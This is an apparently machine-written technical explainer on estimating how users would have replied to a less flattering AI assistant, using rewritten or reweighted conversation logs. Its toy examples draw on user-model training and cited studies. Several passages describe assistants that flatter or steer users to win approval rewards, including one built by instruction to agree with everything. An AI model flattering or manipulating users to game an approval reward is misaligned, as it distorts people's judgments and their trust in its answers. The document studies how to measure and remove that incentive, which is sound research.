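# Estimating what users would have said to a different assistant by rewriting or reweighting conversations

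## What has to be estimated, and why the log does not contain it

Companies that run AI assistants log the assistants' conversations with users and use the logs to measure how an assistant performs and to train the next one. A log records how users replied to the assistant they had, but developers often need to know how users would have replied to a different one, perhaps one that flatters less. Estimating those replies from the log is a case of what reinforcement learning researchers call off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions (here, what to write), and off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy collected.

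A developer can estimate what users would have said to a different assistant in two main ways. One is to rewrite the assistant's side of a recorded conversation and have a model of the user generate new replies. The other is to keep the recorded conversations unchanged but give some more weight than others, so that the collection resembles the conversations the other assistant would have had. Both methods estimate the same quantities, which this section describes first.

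A user, Nadia, tells an assistant that she skipped her sister's housewarming because her sister had forgotten her birthday, and asks whether that was wrong. The assistant replies that her feelings are completely valid and that few people have the strength to draw a line like that. Nadia writes back that she was right and that her sister should apologise. An assistant that flattered her less might have asked whether her sister knew Nadia was hurt. The thing to estimate is what Nadia would have written in reply to that question. The log contains only her reply to the message she received, and nobody can go back and show her the other one instead.

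Assistants like the one Nadia met are easy to build. The user study *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) made one with a page of instructions telling the model to agree with whatever the user stated, even when it had doubts, and to back down whenever the user pushed back. Such assistants change what people think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds, some with an assistant that affirmed what they had done and some with one that did not. People who got the affirming assistant rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the conflict. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews further experiments in which agreeable models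 made users more certain and more extreme in their attitudes. These results are all averages over groups, so they cannot establish what Nadia would have written.

### Notation and a running example

The user's turn t is u_t, and the assistant's reply to it is a_t. The history h_t is the conversation through that reply, u_1, a_1, …, u_t, a_t. The logging assistant, π_log, is the one that produced the log (the "behaviour policy" in reinforcement learning). The reference assistant, π_ref, is the trusted assistant whose users' replies the developer wants to know about (the "target" or "evaluation" policy). Each assistant picks its turn from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far, π(a_t | h_{t−1}, u_t). The user's next turn comes from a distribution P(u_{t+1} | h_t), and a user model is anything that estimates this distribution.

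A whole conversation τ then has a probability that splits into alternating factors. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write it in nearly this form:

P_π(τ) = P(u_1) · π(a_1 | u_1) · P(u_2 | h_1) · π(a_2 | h_1, u_2) · P(u_3 | h_2) · …

Replacing the logging assistant with the reference assistant changes every π factor but leaves the P factors the same, because a user reacts to the words on the screen. If the reference assistant had written the same flattering sentence, Nadia would have been just as likely to reply as she did. Otherwise, a log from one assistant would be useless for learning about another.

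The opening factor P(u_1) describes who uses the assistant and what they first ask. Treating it as the same for every assistant is an idealisation, because over months it may well depend on the assistant. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the affirming assistant than to the other one. A flattering product could therefore end up with different users from a plain one, and estimates from the flattering product's log would describe its own users.

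Now some numbers, invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Every assistant turn is either flattering or neutral, and every user reply either agrees with the assistant or does not. The logging assistant flatters with probability 0.8 and the reference assistant with probability 0.1. Users agree with probability 0.7 after a flattering turn and 0.4 after a neutral one, and nothing earlier in the conversation matters. For every thousand replies this gives:

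| Assistant turn | Replies in the log | Agree | Replies under the reference assistant | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 800 | 560 | 100 | 70 |
| Neutral | 200 | 80 | 900 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 1,000 | 430 |

The logged agreement rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. Under the reference assistant it would be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43. A developer who used the logged rate would overestimate this by 0.21. One who looked only at replies to neutral turns would get 0.40, which is slightly too low because the reference assistant occasionally flatters. In this toy case the log contains everything needed to calculate 0.43, even though it doesn't contain the thousand conversations on the right-hand side of the table.

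### A training objective that needs the other replies

Such a number is useful in training as well as evaluation. A developer who rewards an assistant for user approval gives it two ways to earn the reward: it can answer well, or it can influence the user until she approves. In the running example, if the assistant gets a reward of 1 each time the user's reply agrees with it, an assistant that always flatters averages 0.7 per turn and one that never flatters averages 0.4, so training will favor flattery.

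Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to remove an agent's incentive to influence the user without specifying which user reactions are good. They divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. The agent gets credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate variable.

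Let a be the action under evaluation, ā a default action, π the policy the agent follows afterwards, Z the delicate variable, and ε everything the model leaves to chance, including whatever is peculiar to this one user. Up to a constant, the path-specific objective is

U(π, a, Z_ā ; ε)

or in words, the utility that results when the agent takes action a and carries on with π, while Z has the value it would have had under ā. Expressions of this shape, with one "would have" inside another, go by the name of nested counterfactuals. *Agent Incentives* (2021) has a compact example about a system that shows people either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect a user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect how much she clicks. The nested counterfactual there is the number of clicks the system would get if she held the opinions she would have arrived at after apolitical content.

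For a conversational assistant, the user's reactions can serve as Z. They are only indirect evidence of what the user believes, since someone can type "you're right" without having changed their mind, but unlike beliefs, they are recorded in the log. The objective then scores the assistant's own turns together with the reactions the user would have had to a default policy.

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways of filling in those reactions. One can freeze the delicate variable at its current value, or assume some rule for how it drifts by itself. The option they call most principled is the policy baseline, in which one picks a trustworthy default policy and works out how the variable would evolve under that policy. Although an opinion can be frozen, a reply to a turn the user has not read yet cannot, so the policy baseline looks like the only sensible choice for replies, with the reference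 assistant as the default policy. In the running example, the agreement part of the reward becomes 0.43 per turn whatever the trained assistant does, so flattery no longer raises the reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that the assistant may still sway people as a side effect of pursuing something else. They tried the idea only in small simulated environments, where the designer can compute Z directly, whereas with real users Z has to be estimated.

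### Average, branched and individual replies

The question "What would users have said to the reference assistant?" can mean at least three things, and a log is much more useful for some of them than for others.

What users would have said can mean the average reply, the distribution of u_{t+1} if the reference assistant had run every conversation from the first turn. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define the effect of a policy this way, by comparing outcomes under one conversational system with outcomes under another. The average covers very different conversations, because the same policy can lead to different histories with different users. In their illustration, a therapist and an internet troll both get a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon steers it back to civility, while the troll opens with an insult and the exchange deteriorates.

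The question can also be about a branched reply. Here the developer keeps a recorded opening up to the user's turn u_t, lets the reference assistant write the next turn, and asks how the user would respond to that. The distribution is

Σ_a π_ref(a | h_{t−1}, u_t) · P(u_{t+1} | h_{t−1}, u_t, a)

where the sum runs over everything the reference assistant might write. Its building block is close to what Fresh and Shin call a message effect, which varies one message and holds the history before it fixed. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues branches too, since it starts from the state the interaction has actually reached and runs the default policy forward from there.

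In the running example, the average reply and the branched reply have the same agreement rate, 0.43, because agreement depends only on the last assistant turn. The two rates differ if flattery has an after-effect. Suppose users who were flattered the turn before agree with a neutral turn at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4, with everything else unchanged. The logged agreement rate at the second reply is then about 0.67. It would be about 0.45 if the reference assistant had written both turns, and about 0.57 if it had written only the second, since most users would have been flattered in the first. A developer who branches late in a recorded conversation and reports the result as the reference assistant's agreement rate would be off by more than half of the true difference between the logged and reference rates.

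Finally, the question can be about an individual reply. Nadia agreed after the flattering turn. Given that she did, what would she have written that same afternoon after the plain one? In symbols, this is P(U_{t+1}(a′) | h_t, u_{t+1}), where U_{t+1}(a′) is her reply had the assistant's turn been a′. This is a different kind of question because we now condition on what she actually wrote.

Judea Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts causal questions into three layers, with association at the bottom (how likely is a disease, given a symptom?), intervention above it (if I take aspirin, will my headache go?) and counterfactuals at the top. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls them seeing, doing and imagining. The raw rate of 0.64 is an association. The average reply and the branched reply are interventions,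 because a developer could in principle measure both by giving a random sample of users the reference assistant, either from the start or from some chosen point on. The individual reply is a counterfactual, and no experiment measures it, because Nadia reads only one of the two turns.

More data doesn't help with that. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that two causal models can agree about every intervention and still define different counterfactuals. The rates 0.7 and 0.4 fit a population in which everyone who agrees after a neutral turn would also have agreed after flattery, but they fit equally well a population in which some people agree only when nobody flatters them. Choosing between these populations requires a coupling, which is an assumption about how one person's replies to two assistants are related.

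Ravfogel and colleagues also complain that work on language models uses these terms loosely, which is true of this subject too. "Counterfactual evaluation" of an assistant nearly always means estimating the average reply, which in Pearl's sense is an interventional quantity rather than a counterfactual one.

### Conditions for reading the average and branched replies off a log

Because the log does not come from an experiment with the reference assistant, the estimate has to rely on three conditions instead. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) states them compactly for decisions made in several stages, and Fresh and Shin work out versions for conversations.

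Consistency requires that the reply in the log is the one the user would have given if the other assistant had said the same words. It fails if users know which assistant they are talking to and discount what it tells them. Fresh and Shin note that it also fails if the system learns from earlier conversations or its developers update it halfway through, since there is then no single logging assistant. They also warn that the same sentence of sympathy can come across as sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one. This is a problem only if the analysis reduces turns to labels instead of using the whole history. In the running example, the label "flattering" covers many different sentences, and if the reference assistant's rare compliments are milder than the logging assistant's, the figure of 0.7 doesn't apply to them.

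Sequential ignorability requires that, given the recorded history, the choice of each assistant turn carries no further information about how the user would reply. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) notes that research on off-policy learning from fixed datasets almost always assumes this. Fresh and Shin doubt that it holds in practice, because a respondent's character affects the outcome and also shapes what she writes, which shapes what the assistant writes next. Their objection is serious for human interlocutors, who pick up on things a transcript leaves out, but it seems too pessimistic for a language model. If the model's only input is the text, Nadia's character can influence its next turn only through the text, so conditioning on the full text accounts for that influence. On Fresh and Shin's own definition, a policy maps the history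 to a distribution over messages, and any randomness left in drawing from that distribution is unrelated to the user.

The condition therefore depends on whether the log contains everything the assistant had. Memory from earlier sessions, a user profile in the hidden instructions, or a routing system that sends some users to a different model would each break it if the log leaves them out. Suppose half the users are easygoing and agree with probability 0.8 after flattery and 0.5 after a neutral turn, while the other half are sceptical and agree with probability 0.6 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.4. Suppose also that the logging assistant recognises the two kinds of user from a memory that the log omits, and flatters easygoing users with probability 0.95 and sceptical users with probability 0.65, which is still 0.8 overall. The neutral turns in the log then go mostly to sceptical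 users, so the logged agreement rate after a neutral turn falls to 0.325, while the rate after flattery rises to about 0.72. Weighting these rates by the reference assistant's probabilities of 0.1 for flattery and 0.9 for a neutral turn gives about 0.36. The right answer is still 0.43, and a log a hundred times as large would still give about 0.36.

Support, or overlap, requires that whatever the reference assistant might say in some situation, the logging assistant could have said there too. This is slightly weaker than Fresh and Shin's condition that every message of interest must have positive probability after every history of interest, because it covers only messages the reference assistant might send. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) gives two-stage counter-examples in which support fails. In one, patients with a certain characteristic never receive the treatment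 in the observed data, so the data are consistent with any value for how they would respond to it. Similarly, if the logging assistant always flatters users who sound upset, the log can't show how those users would respond to a reply without flattery. Fresh and Shin also warn that even when every turn has positive probability, long histories may be so specific that each occurs only once and no comparable conversation exists.

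If all three conditions hold, the P factors learned from the log also apply to the reference assistant, and its own π factors complete the product. One can then either simulate conversations from that product or weight each logged conversation by its importance weight. The P factors cancel in this weight, leaving the ratio of the two assistants' π factors.

### The limit over more than one step

Even when the three conditions hold, the path-specific objective is hard to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues state that, apart from effects over a single time step, the path-specific effects in their setting are not identifiable from experiments. This means that even running every possible randomised trial would not be enough to compute them without further assumptions.

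*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the reason. It shows that the effect of X on Y along some paths, with others blocked, is unidentifiable exactly when X reaches some variable W by an open path, and one open path and one blocked path both lead from W to Y. For example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia is W, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. To estimate the effect, we would need the patient's pneumonia with AZT for the direct path and the same patient's pneumonia without AZT for the antibiotic path, and no trial shows both. If we instead hold painkiller use to what it would have been without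 AZT, the effect is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) calls such a variable a "recanting witness". For questions about paths in general, it proposes restating them so that a future randomised trial could test them, without referring to two worlds at once. For a single turn of conversation, such a trial could show Nadia the reference assistant's turn and the scorer the trained assistant's. Over several turns that isn't enough. Suppose Nadia may phone her sister between two turns. Whether she calls changes what she writes next, and it also affects the score directly if the score includes whether the two made up. Calculating the objective requires both whether she would have called after the trained assistant's turn and whether she would have called after the reference assistant's, but only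 one of these can be observed.

Farquhar and colleagues say that extra assumptions can close the gap, such as independence between what happens in the two versions, which a designer can build into a simulation, and that milder assumptions sometimes give bounds. How much this matters for an assistant depends on the score. If the score depends only on the words of the conversation, only the assistant's later turns are needed in both versions, and the developer controls the randomness in those turns and can draw them independently. The objective then depends on users only through their replies to the reference assistant, which means the average reply or, from a recorded opening, the branched one. If the score also depends on what happens in Nadia's life outside the conversation, the objective also depends on how she would have acted in both versions of the evening, which has to come from an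 assumption.

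## Rewriting the assistant's earlier turns

Counterfactual relabeling is the name for rewriting the assistant's side of a recorded conversation and simulating the user's replies. It needs a recorded conversation u_1, a_1, …, u_T, a_T, access to the reference assistant, and a user model P̂, where the hat marks an approximation to the real users' distribution P. The steps are:

1. Choose the turn t at which the new version departs from the record, and keep everything up to and including the user's message u_t.
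2. Draw a new assistant turn a′_t from π_ref(· | h_{t−1}, u_t), giving the reference assistant only the conversation so far.
3. Delete the recorded turn a_t and everything after it, including the user's messages.
4. Draw the user's reply u′_{t+1} from P̂(· | h_{t−1}, u_t, a′_t).
5. Draw the next assistant turn from the reference assistant given the new history, then another user reply, and continue until the simulated user stops or the conversation reaches a set length.
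6. Repeat this for many recorded conversations, several times each, and average the quantity of interest, such as the agreement rate.

With t = 1, the procedure keeps only the user's opening message and estimates the average reply. With a later t, more of the text comes from a real person, but the procedure estimates the branched reply. These two quantities differ if flattery affects later replies.

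*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) applies this kind of procedure to coding agents. It replays a recorded session with a new agent. After each agent turn, a simulator checks the agent's work against a list of the user's intents, updates the status of each intent, and writes the next message in the user's style. The score multiplies success by (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1), where n_real and n_sim count the messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five and the simulated user needed eight, a success counts for two thirds. This score is possible only because the simulated user can send more or fewer messages than the real one did. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), an evaluation of role-playing chatbots, keeps only a fixed opening for each conversation, so no chatbot continues a history that another one produced.

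### Why the recorded replies have to go

Step 3 discards the words of real people, the most valuable part of the log, because those words may not fit the conversation once the assistant's turn has changed. Suppose the assistant praised Nadia for drawing a line, and she replied, "You're right, I did draw a line, and she should apologise," then asked for help putting that in a text message. If the praise is replaced with a question about whether her sister knew she was hurt, Nadia's recorded reply agrees with something nobody said and leaves the question unanswered. Her request for a text message also makes sense only if she has already decided that her sister owes her an apology, and she might not have decided that after being asked the question.

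In the running example, a developer who rewrites the assistant's turns but keeps the logged replies will measure an agreement rate of 0.64 for any reference assistant, because the replies haven't changed. Training a user model on the edited conversations would be worse. The model would predict 64% agreement after both flattering and neutral turns, which erases the effect the developer wanted to study.

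Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how often recorded questions become invalid when a model's answers replace the original ones. They used QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage she cannot see and another answers from it. In the 100 conversations they read, 23% of the questions had become invalid. In 44.0% of these cases, a pronoun or phrase had lost its referent. In one, the human answerer had named a band's first song, but the model replied that it could not answer, so "it" in the next question, "How did it fare?", referred to nothing. In 39.1%, the question no longer fitted the conversation, like one about Billy Graham's "mumps diagnosis" after an answer that didn't mention the mumps. In the remaining 16.9%, the question still read naturally, but its correct answer had changed. For example, "this change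 in crew" had referred to one musician's return to a band and now referred to another musician's departure.

A better model would not have prevented all of this, because 37.0% of the lost referents arose when the model gave a different but equally correct answer to an open question. Repairing the questions didn't help much. Li and colleagues wrote a program that found questions with lost referents and filled in the missing names, but for every pair of models they compared, the repaired test and human judges still agreed on the better model for fewer than 70% of passages. The repaired question is still a follow-up to the old answer, and people ask different things when they talk to a different answerer. When the researchers had people question four models directly, about a third of the questions put to three of them had no answer in the passage, compared with a fifth in the original conversations.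 The share was also about a fifth for the fourth model, which declined to answer much less often.

The figure of 23% is probably too low for conversations like Nadia's, since "you're right" makes sense after almost any statement. A check for broken references would pass the phrase even if she would never have written it in reply to the new turn. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents, and such a message makes no sense if the replacement agent did not make the error.

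Replaying old user turns also distorts comparisons between assistants. *TurnFlow* (2026) took a simulated user's messages from conversations with one model and replayed them unchanged to another. Scores rose or fell a lot depending on which model the messages came from. Replacing the simulated user, which reacted to the assistant's replies, with fixed templates that gave the same information raised scores by 7.0 points, apparently because scripted conversations are easier.

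Keeping the users' recorded replies is sometimes reasonable. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's own earlier messages affect its later work. They replaced all of the model's turns except the last with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Normalised scores rose by 0.027 on average over 2,973 conversations. The user messages revealed a fixed task piece by piece, so most of what the user had to say did not depend on the assistant. However, the researchers state that their effects exclude any later adaptation by the user, which an estimate of users' replies needs to include. *Tokengeist* (2026) also keeps recorded user turns, but it draws four candidates for each assistant reply and uses the one closest to the recorded reply. The user's next message then usually still fits, but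 the method can't be used for a reference assistant that would have said something quite different.

### A fresh turn or a minimal edit

Step 2 draws a complete new turn from the reference assistant. Researchers often edit the recorded turn instead, changing only one property, for example by removing the flattery but keeping the advice. This isolates the effect of flattery, but it doesn't show what users would have said to the reference assistant, because that assistant may also write shorter messages, ask more questions and give different advice.

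Suppose users agree with the reference assistant's neutral turns at the usual rate of 0.4, but would agree with the logging assistant's flattering turns at a rate of 0.5 after the flattery is removed, because those turns still take the user's side. A developer who used the edited turns in place of the reference assistant's neutral ones would get 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52, but the right answer is 0.43. The edited turns may also be sentences that neither assistant would write.

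Edits can be very informative for the narrower question about one property when the responder is a model. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes such an experiment with the roles reversed. The researchers rewrote a single message from a person discussing a board game with an assistant, kept the history fixed, and ran the assistant on both versions. When they changed a question about future play to ask about the move just made, the share of replies containing a report on the board rose from 16% to 94%. They had first tried simulating whole participants, but the resulting conversations differed from human ones. Edits to the assistant's side can't be tested as cleanly, because a human user can't be rerun from the same point in the conversation.

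Edits also change more than the editor intends. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward models, which score an assistant's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. It examines how much a score depends on one attribute of an answer, such as its length or sentiment. Having a language model rewrite each answer to change that attribute, then comparing the scores, can mislead because the model may make other changes too. If it corrects the spelling while changing the sentiment, the difference in scores reflects both changes.

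Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Let R be the score and Re(y, w) a rewrite of the text y that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For a text that starts out with the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate of its effect is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

and the RATE estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

so that both texts in the comparison have gone through the rewriter. For a text that starts out without the attribute, the order is reversed, and the final estimate averages over all the texts.

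To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect on the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant and scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. The rewrite of that rewrite started with a vowel again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate is therefore −2.0, while the RATE estimate is zero. Over the whole collection, adding more typos moved the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

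RATE is provably right on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute. Both assumptions are doubtful for flattery. Removing compliments probably shortens a message and adding them lengthens it, so the change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite. An interaction is also plausible, since a compliment may seem less sincere in polished prose than in casual prose.

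RATE is harder to apply to users than to reward models, because no real person has read either of the two texts it compares. Suppose a user model puts the probability that the user agrees at 0.70 after a flattering turn, and the rewriter removes the flattery but also makes the tone stiffer, which lowers the probability by 0.05. The rewrite gets 0.35. A second rewrite, which restores the flattery but keeps the stiffer tone, gets 0.65. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.35 for flattery, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.30, which is correct. But the original turn is the only text a real user replied to, and RATE leaves it out of the comparison. RATE therefore measures the user model's sensitivity to flattery, which may differ from that of real users.

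### Rewritten conversations as training data

Most earlier work on altered dialogues aimed to produce more training or test data rather than to estimate what users would have said. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. Several of the best-known systems don't involve predicting how a user would reply, even though the name suggests that the new dialogues show what would have happened.

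*Counterfactual Data Augmentation via Perspective Transition for Open-Domain Dialogues* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents CAPT, a system that writes alternative responses to a single social media post. It picks a different keyword for the response and regenerates it, holding fixed the random noise that would have produced the recorded response. For a post about lying awake coughing, the keyword "doctor" leads to a response asking whether the writer has seen one. Each exchange ends with the response, so CAPT doesn't need to predict a reply to it.

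Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *CAUSE*, used GPT-4 to rewrite the assistant's last turn in booking dialogues so that a satisfied user would be dissatisfied, or the reverse. Human annotators, who judged satisfaction before the user's next message, confirmed the switch in 63.8% of cases in one dataset and 80.3% in the other. In the second dataset, GPT-4 made 86.2% of the satisfactory turns unsatisfactory but only 14.5% of the unsatisfactory turns satisfactory. A developer who wants to turn bad assistant turns into good ones should therefore check the edits by hand. Abolghasemi and colleagues did not create counterfactual versions of whole dialogues, which they considered to require more complicated methods.

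Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe CFCRS in *Improving Conversational Recommendation Systems via Counterfactual Data Simulation*. It generates whole dialogues about films by changing the user's preferences, not the assistant's behaviour. It picks changes that make the recommender's predictions worse, generates a matching sequence of films, actors and genres, and inserts these into sentence templates. Training on these dialogues improved recommendations. For one recommender, the share of cases in which the right film was among the top ten suggestions rose from 0.170 to 0.206. The dialogues were useful because they were difficult for the recommender, but they are not evidence of what real users would say.

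The system closest to relabeling comes from Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. They start from the idea that language models are bad at planning how to steer a conversation but good at spotting afterwards where it went wrong. Their method has four components:

- A hindsight controller (GPT-3.5 with a prompt) reads a finished dialogue, picks three assistant turns that could have been better, and suggests replacements. The system uses one of the three, chosen at random, and cuts the dialogue off there.
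- A forward model, which the researchers fine-tuned on the recorded dialogues, writes the rest of the conversation for both speakers.
- A reward model, again a prompted language model, scores the new dialogue after reading a few examples with known scores.
- An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains an assistant on the recorded and regenerated dialogues together, without any new conversations with people.

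Hong and colleagues first considered using language models without fine-tuning as the forward model, but found that many wrote overly agreeable and formal replies, which made the regenerated dialogues turn out too well. Even after fine-tuning, the forward model tended to answer as an average user would, because the beginning of a dialogue often gives little sign that a user will be hard to persuade. They therefore trained a second forward model on the least successful quarter of the dialogues and used it some of the time.

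They tried the method on two tasks. The first was emotional support, with 1,053 recorded dialogues in which people rated the strength of their negative feelings before and after. The second was persuading people to donate up to $2 to Save the Children, with 1,017 dialogues. Fifteen people tested the assistants on each task. In the emotional support task, negative feelings fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale with the hindsight-trained assistant and by 1.4 with the best alternative. In the persuasion task, the average donation was 0.57 with the hindsight-trained assistant and 0.52 with one trained on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. The gap was much larger with simulated donors, at 0.85 against 0.64.

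The result with real donors is weak evidence. Fifteen people had three conversations each, so there were at most 45 per assistant, and the standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.62. If those conversations are independent, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.15. Hong and colleagues attribute the larger gap in simulation to the simulated donors, half of whom were designed to be unfriendly or sceptical. Those donors were also GPT-3.5 with a personality prompt and no fine-tuning, so the simulated results may be a poor guide to how real people behave.

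The method's regenerated dialogues are not estimates of what users would have said to a reference assistant, even if the method trains excellent assistants. The hindsight controller has access to how the conversation ended, so its choice of turn carries information about the user. In the example from the discussion of sequential ignorability, easygoing users agree with a neutral turn 50% of the time and sceptical users 30% of the time. If the controller replaces flattery with a neutral turn only for users whose later messages reveal them as sceptical, real users of that kind would agree with the new turn 30% of the time. The forward model isn't given the later messages, so it will generate agreement at the average user's rate of 40%.

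The controller also looks for a turn that better serves its goal. If the goal is user approval, it will add flattery wherever it is missing, and the agreement rate in the regenerated dialogues will move towards 0.7 instead of 0.43. The forward model also writes the later assistant turns in the recorded assistant's style. In the after-effect version of the running example, if the reference assistant writes the first turn and the logging assistant writes the second, the agreement rate at the second reply is about 0.64. That is close to the logged 0.67, whereas the reference assistant would get 0.45 by writing both turns.

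These choices make sense for training, where the aim is to give the learning algorithm examples of strategies the recorded assistants rarely tried. To estimate users' replies instead, a developer would have to use the reference assistant as the rewriter, hide the rest of the conversation from it, and let it write all the later assistant turns too. These changes give the six steps at the start of the section, and the forward model then only has to write the user's turns.

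Untuned models' tendency to agree too readily matters even more in that role. Suppose a user model agrees with 0.8 of flattering turns and 0.6 of neutral turns, while real users agree with 0.7 and 0.4. The estimated agreement rate under the reference assistant is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62. The logged rate is 0.64, so switching to the reference assistant would appear to make almost no difference, when it would actually lower agreement by 0.21.

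## Simulating the user's new replies

Relabeling depends on a user model P̂ that predicts how real users would respond to assistant turns they never read. A developer can get one by fitting a model to the users' messages in the log, or by asking an existing AI assistant to play the user.

### Fitting a user model and running it

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, define the task of a simulator as modelling the probability of a participant's next utterance, given the conversation so far and any background on that person. Without the background, this is the user model P(u_{t+1} | h_t). Fitting it means choosing the parameters θ that give the recorded user turns the highest probability:

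θ̂ = argmax_θ Σ_i Σ_t log P_θ(u_{t+1}^i | h_t^i)

where i runs over the logged conversations. A language model writes a turn one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so each of these log-probabilities is a sum over the tokens of the user's turn. The assistant's turns are part of the history, but their own probabilities don't enter the sum, so the model learns to reply to them and not to write them. Leaving counts as a user turn as well. The training data mark the end of each conversation with a special token, which the model has to predict like any other.

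In the running example, the likelihood is highest when the model's agreement probabilities equal the shares in the log, 0.7 after flattering turns and 0.4 after neutral ones. The estimate for the reference assistant requires these two numbers, although fitting the model did not involve that assistant.

To get the replies under the reference assistant, the developer alternates the two models. For the user's reply after two assistant turns, the distribution is

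P_ref(u_3) = Σ P(u_1) · π_ref(a_1 | u_1) · P(u_2 | h_1) · π_ref(a_2 | h_1, u_2) · P(u_3 | h_2)

where the sum runs over every possible u_1, a_1, u_2 and a_2. This is the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986 for treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes. The user's reply u_2 has the role of the patient's condition: it depends on the assistant's first turn, and the second turn depends on it. Nobody can list every possible conversation, but drawing each turn from its own factor produces whole conversations with the right probabilities. Averaging over many of them approximates the sum.

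The sum is short enough to write out for the version of the running example in which flattery has an after-effect, so that users agree with a neutral turn at a rate of 0.6 if the turn before it was flattering. What the user says at u_2 makes no difference there, which leaves four combinations of assistant turns:

| Turns by the reference assistant | Probability | Agreement at u_3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
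| Flattering, flattering | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Flattering, neutral | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.054 |
| Neutral, flattering | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.063 |
| Neutral, neutral | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.324 |

The products add up to 0.448, the 0.45 given earlier for this case.

In practice, P̂ replaces P, so the estimate is only as accurate as P̂ is in the conversations that the reference assistant produces. The likelihood, however, measures how well P̂ fits the conversations that the logging assistant produced.

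### A prompted assistant or a trained user model

The quickest way to get a user model is to tell an AI assistant to play a user with a given goal and write the next message. This requires no data, but developers have trained these assistants to be thorough, polite and cooperative, and they stay that way when playing users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's messages. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. After removing near-duplicates, they trained on 343,951 conversations. They kept all of a user's conversations in the same split, so that the test users were new to the model. A conversation with K turns gives K + 1 training examples, and the target of the last one is a marker that ends the conversation.

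Each example also includes a short summary of what the user wants, so that a researcher can give the simulator a task. GPT-4o wrote these summaries from the complete conversations, so they can include things the user decided only later in the conversation. Naous and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3, which Meta had trained only to continue text. Starting from the version Meta had tuned as an assistant gave a worse fit.

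They measured the fit by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 7.4 on the users' turns. The assistant version of Llama 3 at the same size had a perplexity of 36.3, even with a prompt that asked for short messages and occasional typos. A smaller assistant version had a lower perplexity, 20.8.

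UserLM was also much better than the prompted assistants at predicting where real users had ended their conversations. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed endings and false alarms, was 64 out of 100, while theirs were at most 15. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. The GPT-4o simulator avoided answering in 39% of cases and UserLM in 94%. When the assistant suggested talking about something else, GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time and UserLM 95%. A simulator that follows the assistant's suggestions as readily as GPT-4o did is a poor choice for measuring how users react to an assistant. However, Naous and colleagues give no human figures for these last two tests, and real people may well accept a change of subject more than 5% of the time.

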